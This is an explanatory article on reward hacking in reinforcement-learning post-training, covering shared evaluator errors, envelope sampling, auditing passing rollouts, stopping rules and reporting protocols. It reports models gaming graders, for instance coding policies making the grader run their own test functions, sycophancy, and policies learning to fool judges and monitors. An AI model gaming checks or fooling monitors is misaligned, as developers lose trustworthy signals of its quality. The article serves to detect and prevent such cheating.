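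The next table compares this pair with evaluators that have the same individual errors but no shared error. The last two rows show how much the top score overstates quality when a developer picks the highest-scoring of 16 equally good outputs, assuming that errors are normally distributed and independent between outputs.

| | No shared error | Shared variance of 60 |
|---|---|---|
| Disagreement between two evaluators (variance) | 20 | 20 |
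| Error variance of the average, two evaluators | 20 | 80 |
| Error variance of the average, ten evaluators | 4 | 64 |
| Overstatement, two evaluators | 7.9 | 15.8 |
| Overstatement, ten evaluators | 3.5 | 14.1 |

The two pairs disagree equally often, although one average has four times the variance of the other. Afrin and Shihab prove that no one can detect the shared error from the evaluators' scores alone. If all the evaluators overrate a certain style, their scores look exactly as they would if the style were better. A developer who sends only disputed outputs to a person will miss these cases.

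Measuring the shared error requires an outside reference, but noise in that reference also looks like shared error. If one person's ratings have a noise variance of 30, the average in the example will appear to have an error variance of 110 instead of 80. With two references, the developer can subtract each from the ensemble's score and take the covariance of the two differences. This gives 80 if the references make independent mistakes, so a test suite and a human reader are a better pair than two related language models.

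Averaging scores from several language models often doesn't help much because the models are too alike. Gupta and Joshi cite a finding that nine leading model judges were worth only about two independent votes. Evaluators that differ before fine-tuning, for example in their pretraining, make a more useful ensemble than copies of one model fine-tuned separately.

### Choosing which outputs to label before training

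An audit of the starting policy's outputs may miss the errors that training will later exploit. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with a method called envelope sampling. The developer first runs a trial in which the policy is trained against the flawed judge. Experts then label a sample of the trained policy's outputs, weighted towards the rarer ones. The developer revises the judge to agree with these labels and starts the real training from the original policy.

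The weighting matters because the trial policy may concentrate on one exploit and leave others to emerge once that one is gone. Let s be the probability of an output under the trial policy, λ the strength of the KL penalty, and S the largest amount by which the judge's errors on two outputs are assumed to differ. If S is the only limit on those errors, the method samples each output in proportion to

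s / (s + (1 − s) × exp(−S/λ))

Suppose S/λ is 5, and the trial policy uses one exploit 90% of the time and another 0.1% of the time. Ordinary sampling would return the first 900 times as often as the second, but envelope sampling returns it only about 8 times as often. With long texts, any single output may have a probability far below exp(−S/λ). The adjustment then almost disappears, and the method is close to labelling ordinary samples from the trial policy.

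A simplified model in the paper shows how many labels this can save. The policy writes a good output 99.9% of the time and otherwise picks one of 100 bad outputs, all of which the judge overrates. A label corrects the judge only for the output labelled. With 71,000 labels on the starting policy's outputs, there is at least a 95% chance that the judge still overrates 12 or more bad outputs, and strong training will favour those. With envelope sampling, about 1,500 labels correct the judge on all 100 with 95% confidence. The saving should be smaller in practice, because a revised judge also becomes more accurate on outputs that resemble the labelled ones.

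In experiments on writing clinical notes and on sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), labels from envelope sampling reduced reward hacking, whereas labels on the starting policy's outputs did not. The method requires an extra training run and assumes that the judge is never too far from the true goal, which a developer usually cannot verify.

### Where to spend trusted checks during training

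A developer may have a trusted checker that costs too much to run on every rollout. *Audit Where Hacks Pay* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies which passing outputs to send to it and what reward to give outputs in which it finds cheating.

The method first checks every pass in the group with the fewest passes, where a false positive has the largest advantage. It then moves to groups with more passes until it has used its audit budget. If every rollout in a group passes, an audit changes nothing unless it catches a cheat.

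The reward given to a rollout caught cheating matters as much as the choice of groups. Suppose a pass earns 1 and a failure 0, and four of 16 rollouts cheat while the other 12 fail. Without an audit, each cheating rollout has an advantage of +1.73 and each failure −0.58. Giving the caught rollouts a reward of 0 makes all 16 rewards equal, so the model learns nothing from them. Giving them −1 reverses the sign of every advantage, so training discourages the cheating as strongly as it would otherwise have encouraged it.

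Li and colleagues tested this on coding problems where the model could make the grader run a test function the model had written. They started with a version of Qwen3-4B that cheated in 24% of rollouts and trained it for 40 steps, with an audit budget of about a third of the passes. In all three runs, the method brought cheating close to zero within about ten steps. When groups were chosen at random under the same penalty and budget rule, the model still cheated in 36% to 52% of rollouts near the end of training, and the audits used about twice as many checks.

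In a second environment, Li and colleagues tested a statistically unbiased design that checked random passes and raised the penalty for a caught cheat from −0.8 to −5.94 to account for cheats left unchecked. Such an extreme penalty can make every other output in the group look good by comparison, including cheats that the audit missed. This design also reduced cheating, but the models finished 6.1 to 11.8 points less accurate on held-out problems. The method that began with the lowest groups gave results within about two points of checking every pass, with 28% as many checks.

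The penalty assumes that the trusted checker is right. Zhang examined programs that had failed a stricter test suite and confirmed only 48% as wrong. A developer who gave all such programs −1 would teach the model that many correct solutions are worse than failing. The experiments also began after cheating had become common, so they do not show how well the method catches a rare exploit before it spreads.

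### Alternating with an oracle

Egashira and colleagues tried a simpler use of trusted checks in their arithmetic experiments, training with a flawed checker on most steps and the correct one at regular intervals. With checkers whose errors had led to a plateau, using the correct checker on one step in ten kept the true success rate rising, though more slowly than using it throughout. With the trigger word "python", which had caused a collapse, one step in ten only slowed the collapse, and preventing it took the correct checker on every second step. In a run of 500 steps with 256 rollouts each, checking one step in ten needs 12,800 trusted checks, and checking every second step needs 64,000.

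In most cases the models kept using the trigger but learned to combine it with correct working, and the flawed checker's false positive rate still rose to nearly 1. Once every output contained the trigger, the flawed checker gave them all the same reward, so the model learned only from the training steps that used the correct checker. This protects the model's ability but leaves the flawed checker useless for evaluating it. A developer who later trained with that checker alone would have no safeguard against the wrong answers it accepts.

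### Ideas from metrics for people

Designers of school tests, bonuses and research rankings have long tried to make metrics harder to game. *Building less-flawed metrics* (Manheim, 2023) reviews their methods, several of which work only if people consider them fair. Perceived fairness does not affect a training algorithm, which can also exploit a metric without understanding it.

Keeping a metric secret works for exams, where pupils know the subject but not the questions. Manheim warns that secrecy becomes less effective as people receive rewards and work out what earned them. A policy in training may receive over a hundred thousand rewards, so secrecy alone cannot protect a training reward for long. Keeping the audit tasks out of training altogether is still worthwhile, as is hiding the verifier's code, since access to the code made cheating much easier in Zeng and colleagues' searches.

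Randomly varying the reward weights or the tests makes gaming less rewarding. Training raises the average reward, so choosing between two verifiers at random has much the same effect as averaging their scores, with added noise. Randomisation helps against exploits that work on only some versions. In the arithmetic experiments, models did not exploit the word "python" when the checker accepted it only half the time. Drawing 5 of 100 hidden tests for each rollout would defeat a patch that hard-codes a few known answers, but a patch that fails 10 of the 100 would still pass 58% of the time. Running all the tests is safer when practical.

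When a score leaves out qualities that matter to the goal, the natural remedy is diversification, which means adding measures to cover more of the goal. Manheim notes that this fails if people can exploit all the measures in the same way. For example, testing more subjects does not help if pupils cheat in every exam. Using several evaluators fails in the same way if they share errors. Each added measure also needs its own audit.

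Post hoc specification means choosing the metric after the work is done. It suits the comparison of finished models, since no policy can have adapted to tests written after training ends. It does not fit inside an ordinary training run, which uses each batch of rewards almost at once, but a developer can train in rounds and drop a component of the reward once it proves exploitable. Manheim suggests letting evaluators only reweight or remove items on a list fixed beforehand, to stop them from choosing a metric that justifies a decision they have already made.

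He also recommends rewarding people for reaching a standard rather than for scoring as high as possible. A coding agent, for example, could get a fixed reward for meeting a speed target. It would then gain nothing from an absurdly high measurement, though it might still cheat to reach the target.

### Checks during the run

Even after repairs, the verifier's error rates can change as the policy changes. Gupta and Joshi cite a verifier without reference answers whose false positive rate rose from 32% to 83% as the models it judged became stronger. In a run where a model graded itself by majority vote, the share of correct rollouts fell from 44.0% to 2.4% while the training reward rose. Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, mentions a run whose reward climbed for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell.

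The developer should therefore regularly score a sample of current rollouts with a trusted checker and use the scores to re-estimate both error rates. These scores should play no part in training. If the developer already uses a trusted checker for audits within training, they should use a different one for monitoring, because the policy may learn to fool the first. Gupta and Joshi describe policies that learned to fool even the stronger judge meant to measure their true quality.

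Someone should also read a sample of rollouts, including the highest-scoring ones. A second model can read far more of them but may miss subtle cheating. In one test on artificial examples of cheating by coding agents, showing a model ten attempts together raised its detection score from 0.45 to 0.63, where 1 is perfect. For cheats that depended on the meaning of the code, the score stayed between 0 and 0.4. If the developer adds the second model's verdicts to the reward, the policy can learn to exploit that model too.

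The invented log below shows how the two rewards can diverge. Every 50 steps, the developer runs the trusted checker on 1,000 rollouts. For simplicity, the ordinary verifier in this example never rejects a correct output.

| Step | Training reward | Oracle reward | Undeserved passes | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 22.0% | 20.0% | 2.0% | 2.5% |
| 50 | 33.0% | 31.0% | 2.0% | 2.9% |
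| 100 | 42.4% | 40.0% | 2.4% | 4.0% |
| 150 | 50.9% | 46.0% | 4.9% | 9.1% |
| 200 | 59.0% | 48.0% | 11.0% | 21.2% |
| 250 | 68.0% | 45.0% | 23.0% | 41.8% |
| 300 | 79.0% | 37.0% | 42.0% | 66.7% |

Before the run, the developer decides to pause if undeserved passes exceed 4% of rollouts, twice their starting share. The run therefore pauses at step 150, while the oracle reward is still rising. A rule based on a fall in the oracle reward would trigger much later, since the drop from 48% to 45% at step 250 is only 1.3 standard errors and the decline becomes unmistakable only at step 300. The rise in undeserved passes from 2.0% to 4.9% is already 3.6 standard errors. The standard error of this rise is small because the developer compares both verdicts on the same rollouts, and the verdicts agree on most of them.

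When training pauses, the developer should read a random sample of passes to find the undeserved ones. At step 150 about one pass in ten is undeserved, so a sample of 50 would almost certainly include some. If the undeserved passes share a trick, the developer should fix the verifier and resume from step 100, before the trick spread, or end the run if the verifier can't be fixed. If they are unrelated near misses, the policy may be improving and failing in less obvious ways, and training can continue under closer watch.

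Fixing the stopping rule in advance matters because a rising training reward makes it tempting to continue. This rule requires enough trusted checks but no theoretical limit, unlike the one based on the angle between two rewards. Small samples can mislead, as Verma found when an evaluation with 36 examples ranked models differently from one with 500. Choosing the saved version with the highest oracle reward also reintroduces the winner's curse, so that version's final score should come from fresh tasks.

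### What to report

Few studies describe their verifiers in enough detail for others to reproduce the errors. Gupta and Joshi propose a reporting protocol to change this.

| Subject | What to report |
|---|---|
| Verifier | Its version and settings, how it extracts answers, which outputs it can judge, and the separate grader used for the final evaluation |
| Verifier error | The false positive and false negative rates (or J, with its margin of error), measured on what the policy writes when training begins and again when it ends; whether the errors are random or systematic; the results of deliberate attacks on model judges; how often a judge gives no valid verdict |
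| Training | The oracle reward beside the training reward, the final and best saved versions, success within one attempt and within several, and the variation between runs |
| Evaluation | More than one model family, comparison runs with random and format-only rewards, benchmarks newer than the model, a contamination check, and results by problem and category |
| Rewards without an answer key | How often the rewards were right, as well as how often the labels were |
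| Data and release | Whether someone has checked the reference answers, whether recorded solutions used for training really succeeded, and the published verdicts and code |

Reporting results for both the final and the best version of a model prevents a good early result from hiding a later collapse. Allowing several attempts per problem can also reveal damage that single-attempt scores miss. Zhu and Kang's model trained on wrong answers beat the untrained model on single attempts, but solved up to 6.1% fewer problems when both had several attempts. Label accuracy and reward accuracy need separate figures because a wrong label often still produces the right reward. In one study that used the majority answer as the label, only 37% of labels were correct at the start, but 92% of rewards were, because most wrong answers did not match the wrong label and so correctly earned no reward.

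For agents, the report should also list the files, tools and network access available during training, because these determine whether a policy could find the answer or alter the verifier. Error rates from both the start and end of the run are especially informative. In the invented log, J falls from 0.98 at the start to 0.33 at step 300, so reporting only the first figure would make the verifier look nearly perfect.
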